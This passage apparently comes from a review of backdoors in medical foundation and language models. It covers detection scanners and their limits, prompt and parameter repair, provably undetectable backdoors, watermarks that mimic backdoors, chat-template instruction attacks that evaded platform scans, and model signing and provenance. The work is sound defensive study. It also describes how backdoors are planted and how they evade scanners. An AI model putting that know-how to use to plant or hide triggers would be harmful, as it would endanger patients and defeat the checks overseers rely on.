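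CLIP-Inspector also compares classes with each other, so it has the same difficulty with yes-or-no diagnoses. It flags a model if the highest class score is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean, which is impossible with fewer than five classes. With two classes, the higher score is always the same number of standard deviations above the mean, whether or not the model is infected. An auditor could add unrelated diagnoses to the list, since an image-text model accepts any phrase as a class, but someone would need to test this on medical models.

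A scanner that searches for noise can also flag an ordinary weakness as a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues note that older methods sometimes find noise that causes errors in clean models too. The pathology experiment described earlier produced such a pattern for a clean model, so a trial on medical models would need many clean ones for comparison.

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for the target class by trying to teach the model something it may already know. For each class, they train a small adapter that pushes the model toward that class, and compare the resulting change $\Delta W$ with the existing parameters $W$. If the model already contains a shortcut to the class, the change should be small and should point in much the same direction as $W$. They combine the two measures as

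$$P_c = z\!\left(\frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}\right) - z\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}\right)$$

where $z$ expresses how far a class is from the typical class. The class with the highest score is the suspect. The method needs the parameters and works best with a small set of clean, labelled images.

The method named the correct target class in 86.7% of infected models, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. Those models were trained on general image collections with 20% of the data poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the method named about three of ten classes on average and included the correct one 42% of the time. This is little better than chance, since picking that many classes at random would include the correct one about 31% of the time.

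Two further scanners cover other kinds of image-text model. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) looks for text triggers in CLIP-type models. A trigger makes the internal vectors of all the words in a phrase unusually similar in an infected text encoder, and the scanner searches for this effect without knowing the trigger. On 3,600 models, it had an F1 score of 89.9%, which combines the share of infected models found with the share of alarms that are correct. *EntropyScan* (2026) is for models that take an image and write text. It examines how they spread their attention over the image, and reports an average F1 score of 98.5%. Both scores depend on the mix of infected and clean models in the test, so they don't predict how many alarms would be correct on a public platform.

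*Assimilation Matters* also found behaviour resembling a backdoor in OpenAI's official CLIP model, though nobody had planted one. A scanner may therefore correctly detect that a model reacts strangely to a certain input even when no attacker caused the reaction. The cause may not matter to a patient if the input can occur in practice, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether to distrust the publisher.

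### Probes of internal activity

Probes compare the activity inside a model when a trigger is present and when it is absent. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and an infected one and selected the ten features whose activity differed most. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize triggered prompts from the activity of those ten features.

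The researchers trained this classifier on one known backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. That is better than guessing but too weak to block prompts automatically in a hospital, where almost all prompts would be harmless. The classifier also requires access to the model's internal activity, a sparse autoencoder already trained for that model, and at least one infected model to train on.

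Another backdoor, which is relevant to patients, made the model give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. In the paper's example, a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed a cleaning product, and the infected model recommends vinegar if the product was bleach. Suppressing one internal feature reduced the unsafe answers by 81%, which suggests that the feature helps to cause the behaviour. The shared features were less useful against a backdoor planted by directly editing the model's parameters.

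A model's internal activity can also reveal poisoned training examples, but someone who downloads only a checkpoint can't use this method. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) assumes access to the full training set. Its method records the model's internal activity for every training image, then looks within each class for outliers or a small separate group. A developer could use it to check data before release, and a hospital could use it to check images it bought for fine-tuning.

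Of these recent detection studies, only Tamang's used medical images. It tested a small classifier, not a foundation model, on chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels. The combined method separated poisoned X-rays from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. But on a standard set of small everyday photographs with 10% poisoning, its AUROC fell to 0.545, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

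This is probably because the method treats a group as suspicious only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. If a share $p$ of the whole dataset is poisoned and the target class originally made up a share $q$, poisoned images make up $p/(p+q)$ of that class. The photographs have ten equal classes, so poisoned images make up half of the target class at 10% poisoning and a third at 5%, where the method still worked.

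Khan and colleagues warn that such methods may be less effective against BAPLe, whose triggered images do not form a single cluster.

The table compares what the detectors need and whether anyone in these studies tested them on medical models.

| Detector | What it inspects | What the defender needs | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Each image | Output probabilities, clean images | None |
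| ConfGuard | Each written answer | Probability of each chosen token | None |
| Neural Cleanse | The model | Parameters, clean images | None |
| MNTD | The model | Many practice models, clean and infected | MedCLIP, 67% correct |
| CLIP-Inspector | The model | Parameters, 1,000 unlabelled images | None |
| LoRA probe (Arazzi and Nocera) | The model | Parameters, ideally clean labelled images | None |
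| *Assimilation Matters* | The text encoder | The model, but no training data or known trigger | None |
| *EntropyScan* | Attention to images | The model, but no training data or known trigger | None |
| Feature probe (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Activity for each prompt | Internal activity, a sparse autoencoder, one known backdoor | None |
| Combined method (Tamang) | Activity for training images | The model and its full training set | Small X-ray classifier |

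### Repairing a prompt with DePLe

A hospital may be able to repair a model without first confirming that it is infected. Khan and colleagues designed DePLe (Defense via Prompt Learning) to counter the infected prompts that BAPLe produces.

DePLe starts a new prompt $p$ from scratch and trains it to classify a small set of clean, labelled images. At the same time, it pushes the new prompt's phrases away from those of the suspect prompt $p'$:

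$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x;p),\,y\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big\lVert f_T([p';y_i]) - f_T([p;y_i])\big\rVert^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. The first term, averaged over the images, rewards correct answers. The second rewards distance between the old and new vectors for each class. All these vectors have length 1, so the squared distance can't exceed 4, which limits how much it can outweigh accuracy. The idea is that BAPLe trained the old vectors to attract triggered images, so a prompt whose vectors are far from the old ones should attract those images less.

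Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four ways of altering each image before classification. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, strong JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing here replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, and pixel deflection swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones. These four methods need no training or labelled images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

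| Model and dataset | No defence | Blur | JPEG | Feature squeezing | Pixel deflection | DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVIDX | 99.6 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 63.8 | **5.1** |
| MedCLIP, RSNA | 99.5 | 51.8 | 46.0 | 65.7 | **31.8** | 33.4 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1 | 55.6 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 47.6 | **19.2** |
| BiomedCLIP, COVIDX | 100.0 | 91.4 | 88.4 | 97.3 | 56.8 | **54.4** |
| BiomedCLIP, RSNA | 99.9 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 96.4 | 51.4 | **30.8** |
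| BiomedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 96.5 | 53.9 | **42.5** |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2 | 66.2 | 55.5 | 81.9 | 42.6 | **21.2** |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 96.6 | **46.6** |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 93.7 | 99.8 | **36.9** |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5 | 54.3 | **45.3** | 77.5 | 46.5 | 66.6 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5 | 83.3 | 68.7 | 86.5 | 79.5 | **51.6** |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0 | 71.1 | **60.2** | 73.6 | 99.1 | 66.4 |

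DePLe had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the 12 tests, but the rate still averaged about 40%. Some of these apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes. On RSNA, the repaired MedCLIP misclassified 32% of ordinary images, close to its attack success rate of 33%. On COVIDX, the repaired BiomedCLIP misclassified only 17% of ordinary images but gave the target class for 54% of triggered ones, so the trigger still had an effect.

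Altering the images helped less and often reduced clean accuracy. Pixel deflection was the most damaging: it cut PLIP's clean accuracy on Kather from 88% to 26%, and on DigestPath it made the attack slightly more successful. JPEG compression was the best defense for QuiltNet on DigestPath, where it beat DePLe on both measures and raised clean accuracy from 90% to 92%. On Kather it stopped more attacks than DePLe, but QuiltNet's clean accuracy was only 78%, compared with 96% after DePLe.

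A trigger might survive a hospital's ordinary image processing. BAPLe's trigger was weaker after strong JPEG compression but still worked 45% to 88% of the time.

### Why not discard the prompt and train a new one?

A hospital that can run DePLe has the original model and clean, labelled images, which are all it needs to train an ordinary new prompt. Replacing the suspect prompt this way would be simpler, and the hospital would not have to decide whether the old one was infected. DePLe also trains its prompt from scratch, and differs only in adding a term to the training objective that pushes the new prompt away from the old one.

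The extra term could help if a new prompt trained without it tended to end up near the infected one. Some resemblance is likely because both prompts have to classify the same ordinary images. BAPLe's noise may also affect models with clean prompts, and a prompt trained to avoid the old vectors might resist it better.

Khan and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they removed the extra term and trained a new prompt on clean images alone. The gain in clean accuracy disappeared, but they do not report the attack success rate for that prompt. It is therefore unclear whether pushing the new prompt away from the suspect one removes any more of the backdoor than simply replacing the suspect prompt.

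Surprisingly, DePLe also raised clean accuracy. On Kather, PLIP reached 94% and QuiltNet 96%, compared with 91% and 90% for clean prompts. Khan and colleagues suggest that the extra term spreads the classes' vectors further apart. If so, pushing away from a harmless prompt might raise accuracy just as much, and the gain would be unrelated to backdoors. They do not report testing this.

They also did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it, and left these for future work. Defences often look stronger against older attacks than against adaptive ones, so the success rates in the table are best read as results against unmodified BAPLe.

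### Repairing the model's parameters

If the backdoor is in the encoders, as in Jin and colleagues' attack on MedCLIP, the parameters themselves need repair. One approach is to reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to clean images and train the model to label them correctly. Jindal and colleagues did this with the noise CLIP-Inspector found, which cut the attack success rate to below 10% and changed clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They repaired the small added network, but the same idea can apply to a whole model.

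Arazzi and Nocera used the reconstructed trigger to train an adapter that counteracts the backdoor. If the trigger was compact, the adapter learned to ignore it. If the trigger covered most of the image, they assumed the reconstruction had failed and fine-tuned briefly on clean images instead. They compared the result with four other repairs, in cases where their method had already identified the right target class.

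| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 54.6% |
| NAD | 12.7% | 64.5% |
| Adapter (Arazzi and Nocera) | 19.9% | 78.2% |
| ANP | 32.2% | 76.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 32.6% | 72.6% |

The two repairs that removed most of the backdoor also did the most damage to ordinary performance. The adapter's results varied widely around their average. Half of the repaired models had an attack success rate below 10%, while a few stayed heavily infected. Every repair used a clean dataset equal in size to 5% of the training set. For a foundation model trained on millions of images, that could be far more images than a hospital has.

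Neither study repaired a medical model. If the developer still offers the original checkpoint, downloading it would be simpler and more certain than trying to repair an altered copy.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a method for preventing backdoors from forming. While fine-tuning a language model on poisoned data, they suppressed the internal features that their earlier comparison had linked to backdoors. On one model, the unsafe country-specific advice appeared in 2% of triggered answers instead of 89%. On another, the rate fell only from 32% to 29%. The method could protect a hospital that fine-tunes a clean model on data it doesn't trust, but the experiment did not repair a model that was already infected.

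### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some backdoors are impossible to find in an amount of computing time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A test that could run for longer than the age of the universe might still find them.

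Their first construction works on any classifier $f$ and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check:

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Someone without the key cannot find an input on which $f'$ and $f$ differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist and that the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A defender who can inspect the model might notice the part that checks signatures, so the proof does not cover a hospital that has downloaded the parameters.

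The second construction does cover the case of a defender with full access. It applies to a simple kind of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses those numbers in a special way and otherwise trains the model honestly. Telling the chosen numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result holds for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

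Neither full-access proof applies to MedCLIP and other medical foundation models, which have many trained layers. The theorem rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every possible backdoor in every kind of model, so a clean scan can never prove safety in general. It doesn't prove that BAPLe or BadMatch is undetectable.

Removing a backdoor can be possible even when finding it is not. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show how to correct a model's answers without determining whether it is infected. A linear function gives the simplest illustration. If the true answer $g(x)$ depends linearly on the input, then for any random shift $r$

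$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(x+r) + g(x-r)\big]$$

The defender can therefore run the model on two shifted inputs instead of $x$ itself, combine the two answers, and repeat this with many random shifts. Even if $x$ contains a trigger, the shifted inputs almost certainly don't, so most of the combined answers will be right.

This works only if the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and another class of functions with a simple structure. The relation between an X-ray's pixels and a diagnosis has no such known form, and adding a large random shift to an X-ray would usually destroy the information needed for a diagnosis. The proof shows that a backdoor can in principle be removed without first being detected, but it does not give hospitals a usable method.

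### Ownership watermarks that resemble backdoors

Developers can also use a hidden response to a trigger to prove that they own a model. Training a medical model is expensive, and someone might copy it and offer it as their own. A developer can therefore train a model to respond unusually to a secret trigger, and later test a suspected copy for the same response. Some older watermarks of this kind make the model misclassify triggered images, so nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether a model had been watermarked or attacked.

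Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a less harmful version, *StealthMark*, for models that outline organs or tumours. Such a model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object and draws the outline where the probability crosses a threshold. StealthMark uses a trigger to shift some probabilities without moving them across the threshold, so the outline stays the same. A tool that estimates which parts of an image influenced the output then displays a pattern like a QR code, which identifies the model's owner.

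The watermark was tested on heart scans, ultrasound videos, and images of the eye and the bowel. With the Segment Anything Model, it appeared more than 95% of the time, and outline quality fell by less than 1%. A scanner that checks for changed diagnoses or outlines might therefore miss this watermark, but one that checks for unusual internal activity might flag it.

Such watermarks are another source of false alarms, and these are hard to resolve because the developer has a reason to keep the trigger secret. Anyone who knows it could try to remove the watermark. An attacker whose backdoor was discovered could also claim that it was only a watermark. A hospital would have to check how the trigger changes the model's answers, perhaps through an independent auditor to whom the developer reveals it in confidence. Repairing the model as a precaution could also erase the developer's proof of ownership,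 since a thief might use the same methods, fine-tuning and pruning, to do so.

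## Which release and verification practices would keep infected versions out?

Checking hashes and signatures would keep out most infected versions substituted after a developer publishes a clean model, but not a model that already had a backdoor when its developer signed it. To guard against such a model, an adopter depends on records of how the developer trained it, tests of its behaviour, and the ability to withdraw a bad version quickly.

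### File hashes

A hospital can check that its download matches the developer's release by calculating the file's hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. A hash is a number calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a number usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing one parameter in a checkpoint produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

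A matching hash proves that the downloaded file is identical to the published one, but not who made it. Someone who uploads an altered copy of MedCLIP can list that copy's hash beside it. An intruder who replaces a file in the genuine repository can often replace the hash on the same page too. The hospital therefore needs to get the hash from a separate place, such as the developer's own website.

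### Publishers' signatures

A signature ties the hashes to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing a whole release at once. The publisher's software calculates the hash $H$ of every file $f_1,\dots,f_n$, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the list:

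$$M = \big(H(f_1),\dots,H(f_n)\big), \qquad \sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(M)$$

The adopter's software recalculates the files' hashes and uses the public key to check that the signature $\sigma$ matches the list of hashes, called the manifest. The check fails if anyone has changed a listed file or the manifest itself. A manifest can cover configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the parameters, but it doesn't cover a prompt or adapter that the hospital later gets from someone else.

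A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved exactly these files, but not that the model is harmless. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the infected model. The adopter also has to know whose key to expect. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their files with their own key, and a check against that key would have succeeded.

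Some publishers use Sigstore, a signing system that can confirm their identity through an online account, so they don't have to protect a long-term key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore combines signatures with a transparency log that lets anyone verify them. A publisher who watches the log could notice a signature they did not make. However, an attacker who takes over that online account may be able to create signatures in the publisher's name. If a publisher instead signs with a private key stored outside Hugging Face, a stolen Hugging Face password alone wouldn't give an attacker the key.

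### Why a signature may not cover the copy a hospital runs

Many hospitals run language models that a third party has converted from the developer's release into a smaller, lower-precision version. This conversion, called quantization, changes almost every byte, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The third party can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't show that the conversion was faithful.

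An independent party could check a converted file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the usual format for such conversions. None recorded enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. The format has no field for the build environment, which includes the compiler and processor type and can cause small differences in arithmetic that change the stored numbers.

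In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tried, with almost no loss of quality. Better records could therefore make many conversions easy to check.

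Checking only part of a file is much weaker. If an attacker has altered $m$ of its $N$ blocks and a checker compares $k$ randomly chosen blocks with a trusted conversion, the probability of missing the change is about

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^k \approx e^{-km/N}$$

If 100 blocks in a million were altered, the checker would need to compare about 30,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. Liu and Tsai also checked for tampering by looking for unusual differences in the parameters, but their test missed a small, targeted edit.

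Even an exact match proves only that the conversion was done correctly. If the original contains a backdoor, a correct conversion can carry it over. Liu and Tsai also exclude attacks in which someone designs the original so that converting it correctly produces a harmful model.

### Records of training origin

A developer can document how a model was made in a provenance record, which lists the datasets, their sources and filters, the training code, the starting checkpoint and any later fine-tuning. If the record includes hashes of these materials and the finished model, and the developer signs it, nobody else can change the record unnoticed.

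The signature proves who made the claims. To confirm them, someone would have to observe the training or repeat it, which few outsiders could afford for a large model. Some research systems create signed records automatically during training, using protected hardware to attest which program ran on which data. These records are harder to fake, but an accurate record can still describe training on poisoned data. A perfect record for QuiltNet would list its YouTube videos and tweets but wouldn't show whether any of them contained a trigger.

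Provenance is still useful after a problem is discovered. If researchers find poisoned images in a public collection, developers with good records can tell which models they trained on it. Goh and colleagues compare this with how drug manufacturers disclose where their ingredients came from.

### Component inventories

A component inventory, often called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), lists what an AI product contains, such as its base model, adapters, datasets and software libraries. A hospital that learns of an infected checkpoint can search its inventories for every product that includes it. A vendor can do the same for its customers.

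The inventory helps only if it identifies the exact version. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every inventory had the basic structure the format requires, but information about limitations, safety risks and intended use was often missing because the tool could only collect what publishers had provided. An attacker could therefore produce an inventory that looks just as complete by copying a legitimate model's description.

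Even an accurate inventory can list an infected model without any sign of the backdoor, because a backdoor is not a separate component. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, propose adding hashes, fine-tuning history and the results of tests for hidden behaviour to the inventory. The test results would be useful if an independent laboratory produced them, but a publisher's own report would add little protection against a dishonest publisher.

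### Safer file formats and malware scans

Some file formats, including the older Pickle format, can run hidden code when a computer loads the file. Verma and Patel cite a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 (roughly 0.04%) of more than a million models on Hugging Face. That count does not measure how many models contain backdoors. The Safetensors format keeps hidden code out of the parameter file, but any scripts that come with the file still need checking.

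According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file for malware each time a publisher changes a repository. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns users and advises the owner to remove it. A file with no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the absence of a warning does not mean the file passed.

Hugging Face also uses scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's tool analyses what the code in a model file does before judging it, because such code can be legitimate. A hospital can run a similar check itself with ClamAV, Cisco's free antivirus engine, which looks for malicious code in common model formats.

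None of these scanners checks the parameters for backdoors, and they also miss hidden instructions in chat templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded infected GGUF files to Hugging Face, and the files passed every scan. Their templates used only ordinary features of the template language, so the scanners had no malicious program to find.

### How platforms responded to the template attack

Fogel and colleagues published their paper in 2026 but had reported the problem to two platforms a year earlier. Hugging Face received the report on June 6, 2025, asked for more detail, and decided a week later that the problem was not a vulnerability in the platform. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future versions.

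LM Studio's developer, whose program runs models on a personal computer, replied on June 20, 2025, that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. This rule is reasonable for specialists who know that a template can contain instructions, but it offers little protection to a hospital whose staff have never opened one, especially when the software loads the template automatically.

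The platforms are also better placed to do this work. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among all the GGUF files on Hugging Face. At ten minutes per template, one reviewer could read them all in about 13 working weeks. An automatic check could then flag new templates that add instructions when a user's message contains a particular phrase. Attackers could disguise such logic, so the check would not catch everything.

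### Who signs models in 2026?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. This would include any medical models. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS standard, reports that Google's model platform Kaggle is adopting the standard too.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign changes to their repositories, but a hospital has to check whether a particular publisher does so. There is little public evidence on how research groups sign the medical models they release. Even a model from a well-known university may be unsigned, so a hospital may have to ask the developer directly for a hash or signature.

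Signing a model is inexpensive compared with training it. A research group could sign its checkpoint, publish the public key on its university website, and use the same key for later releases. This would make it much harder to impersonate the group, but it would not protect against a dishonest member with access to the key.

### One download, from publisher to clinic

A hospital that wants to use an open-weight model to help read chest X-rays should start from the link on the developer's website or in the original paper. It should then choose a fixed version, identified by a permanent code, and save its own copy so that later changes on the hosting platform don't affect it.

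Next, the hospital checks the file's hash and signature before loading it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature procedure for models in the company's catalogue. The adopter downloads the exact model version, the separate signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free program that checks them against each other. The program reports an error if any file has changed. NVIDIA's software checks hashes automatically during some downloads, but a signature also proves who published the files.

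Prompts, adapters and chat templates need their own checks because each may come from a different publisher. The hospital can extract the chat template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the developer's original. In the attacks by Fogel and colleagues, the hidden instructions added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. Organisations often add their own instructions, so a difference does not prove an attack, but someone should be able to explain every changed line. Training a replacement prompt from clean images is safer than using one from an outside firm.

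The hospital then tests the complete combination on a computer with no internet connection and no access to live patient records, which limits what hidden code could steal or damage. This isolation doesn't reveal a backdoor, so the hospital should also compare the model's score on a public dataset with the developer's published score, and check whether harmless marks or phrases change its answers. Available scanners may add some evidence, but they are too unreliable for a clean result to rule out a backdoor.

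Before the model affects care, the hospital can run it silently beside a second model built from a different checkpoint. Staff can then review the cases where the two disagree, although this reveals a backdoor only when a trigger happens to appear.

Once the model is in use, the hospital should log each input and output, along with the exact versions of the model, prompt, adapter and template. Suppose the hospital uses the model to read 50,000 X-rays a year and later learns that a mark found on 1% of them was a trigger. Staff could use the log to find and re-read about 500 images. Without it, they might not know which patients the infected version had assessed.

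If a version turns out to be infected, the hospital needs to stop using it, return to an earlier trusted version or to human reading, and review the affected patients. It should also tell the developer and the platform, because other hospitals may have downloaded the same file. Removing the file from the platform does not remove those copies, so a small public notice page that hospitals can follow would help the developer warn those hospitals.

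### What can a small hospital manage?

Goh and colleagues propose dividing the work before deployment among three groups. Developers or vendors document where the data and model came from. The hospital's IT security team checks those records and the results of backdoor tests, and a clinical committee oversees tests of medical performance. They recommend that the hospital investigate a model that fails instead of only rejecting it, because the failure could reveal an attack. They do not report a trial of the plan.

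A small hospital may have no machine-learning specialist, but it can still do much of the routine work.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Realistic option for a small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Check the source, version, hash and signature | Hospital IT security | Do it with free software |
| Check prompts, adapters and templates | IT staff with a model specialist | Use only the developer's own files |
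| Test for backdoors | Vendor or independent laboratory | Ask for the report and the exact version tested |
| Test medical performance | Clinical committee | Use past cases and a public test set |
| Run a second model | Vendor or group of hospitals | Compare a sample, or have a clinician read each case first |
| Log and withdraw versions | IT security and clinical staff | Keep version records and a tested way to switch the model off |

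A group of small hospitals could share the cost of the specialist tests, but only if they all run exactly the same files. Testing one checkpoint provides little evidence about a later version or about the same model with a new adapter.

Limiting the model's job would reduce the harm an infected version could do, though it would not keep one out. Goh and colleagues recommend starting with a clearly bounded task and requiring human approval for important actions, such as changing a patient's record.

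### The four-layer framework for health care

Abtahi and colleagues combine many of these measures in a framework published in January 2026 in a journal from JMIR, a digital health publisher. Its four layers are monitoring, active defences, governance and safer design. They present it as a plan that still needs testing, and the evidence is much stronger for some layers than for others.

The first proposed layer centres on MEDLEY, a system for comparing models from several vendors. Staff would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual increases in disagreement for one group of patients or one type of case.

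Ordinary disagreements between models could hide a rare trigger. Abtahi and colleagues say expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If two models disagreed on 4% of X-rays, a hospital with 1,000 X-rays a week would have about 40 disagreements, and chance alone would often move that number by six or more. One extra error a week from a backdoor would not stand out in the total, though it might if staff noticed that all the extra cases contained the same mark. MEDLEY has not been tested clinically, so its costs and false alarm rate are also unknown.

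The second layer adds adversarial training on hostile inputs and methods for combining updates from several hospitals without letting one bad contributor dominate. Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study. The combining methods apply when hospitals train a model together, so they don't help a hospital that downloads a finished checkpoint. Abtahi and colleagues also write that sophisticated attackers can defeat the combining methods.

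Governance, the third layer, covers compulsory testing, gradual deployment and plans for responding to incidents. If a hospital deploys a model gradually, starting with a tenth of its patients, a backdoor that affects all groups equally can at first reach only about a tenth as many of them. The framework includes no experiment showing that these rules would reveal a hidden trigger. Abtahi and colleagues name provenance tracking as the main defence against a compromised supplier and adversarial testing as the second.

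The final layer includes supplier checks and models whose outputs must obey medical rules. For example, the dental program Dynasmile reduces a video to eight measurements and 13 points on the face and mouth. Software could reject a set of points that no human face could produce. This check works less well against a backdoor that changes "pneumonia" to "normal", because "normal" is a plausible result for a chest X-ray.

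Abtahi and colleagues also recommend regular staff training, including simulated attacks by a security team. This training could help clinicians report a suspicious pattern instead of treating each mistake separately, but the researchers do not measure its effect.

### What the law requires

Since March 29, 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity duties for connected medical devices. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise such a device must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and supply a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones.

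The section does not mention backdoors in trained parameters. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 lists data poisoning among the threats to AI-enabled devices, but guidance is not legally binding. A company could therefore supply a complete software inventory without testing its model for triggers.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to attacks on pre-trained components. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing, which is true in the narrow sense that Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test.

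These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a change in July moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as medical devices usually are.

How far the rules reach depends on who supplies the model and for what purpose.

| Case | US Section 524B | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
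|---|---|---|
| Free release for research only | No duty on the research group unless it seeks authorisation for a device | No duty on the research group; a company that builds a high-risk device from the model takes on the duty |
| Vendor's medical product | Applies if the product is a connected device that needs FDA authorisation | Will apply if the product needs assessment by an outside body under EU device law |
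| Hospital's own adaptation | Applies if the hospital seeks authorisation for a connected device | May apply if the hospital substantially changes a high-risk product; some tools made for its own patients may fall outside |

The hospital's legal position is the least certain. An adapted model may count as a medical device even if the hospital never intended to sell it, and both legal systems treat some uses of software differently, so a hospital would need legal advice about its particular tool. A free checkpoint can enter clinical use even if its original developer never had a duty to test it for backdoors.

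### Matching practices to release routes

| Release route | Practice that would block it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy under a plausible name | Follow the developer's own link and check the signature against the developer's key | The developer may not sign its models |
| Takeover of a publisher's account | Keep a fixed local version and require a signature from a key stored elsewhere | A first download may have no signature; account-based signing may fail if the attacker controls that account |
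| Insider or intruder at the developer | No reliable block; audited training records and independent tests reduce the risk | The signature is genuine and the testers may not find the trigger |
| Prompt from an outside firm or public repository | Train a replacement on the original model | The hospital needs labelled images, and a learned trigger may still have some effect |
| Shared adapter | Accept only signed adapters from a trusted publisher and test them with the main model | Repositories lack strong signing and automatic backdoor checks for adapters |
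| Altered chat template | Compare it with the developer's original | Someone must judge whether each change is legitimate |
| Altered lower-precision copy | Convert the signed original in-house or repeat the conversion exactly | Popular releases lack the necessary records, and the original itself may be infected |
| Intruder on the hosting platform | Check a signature made outside the platform | Unsigned models depend on the platform's own security |
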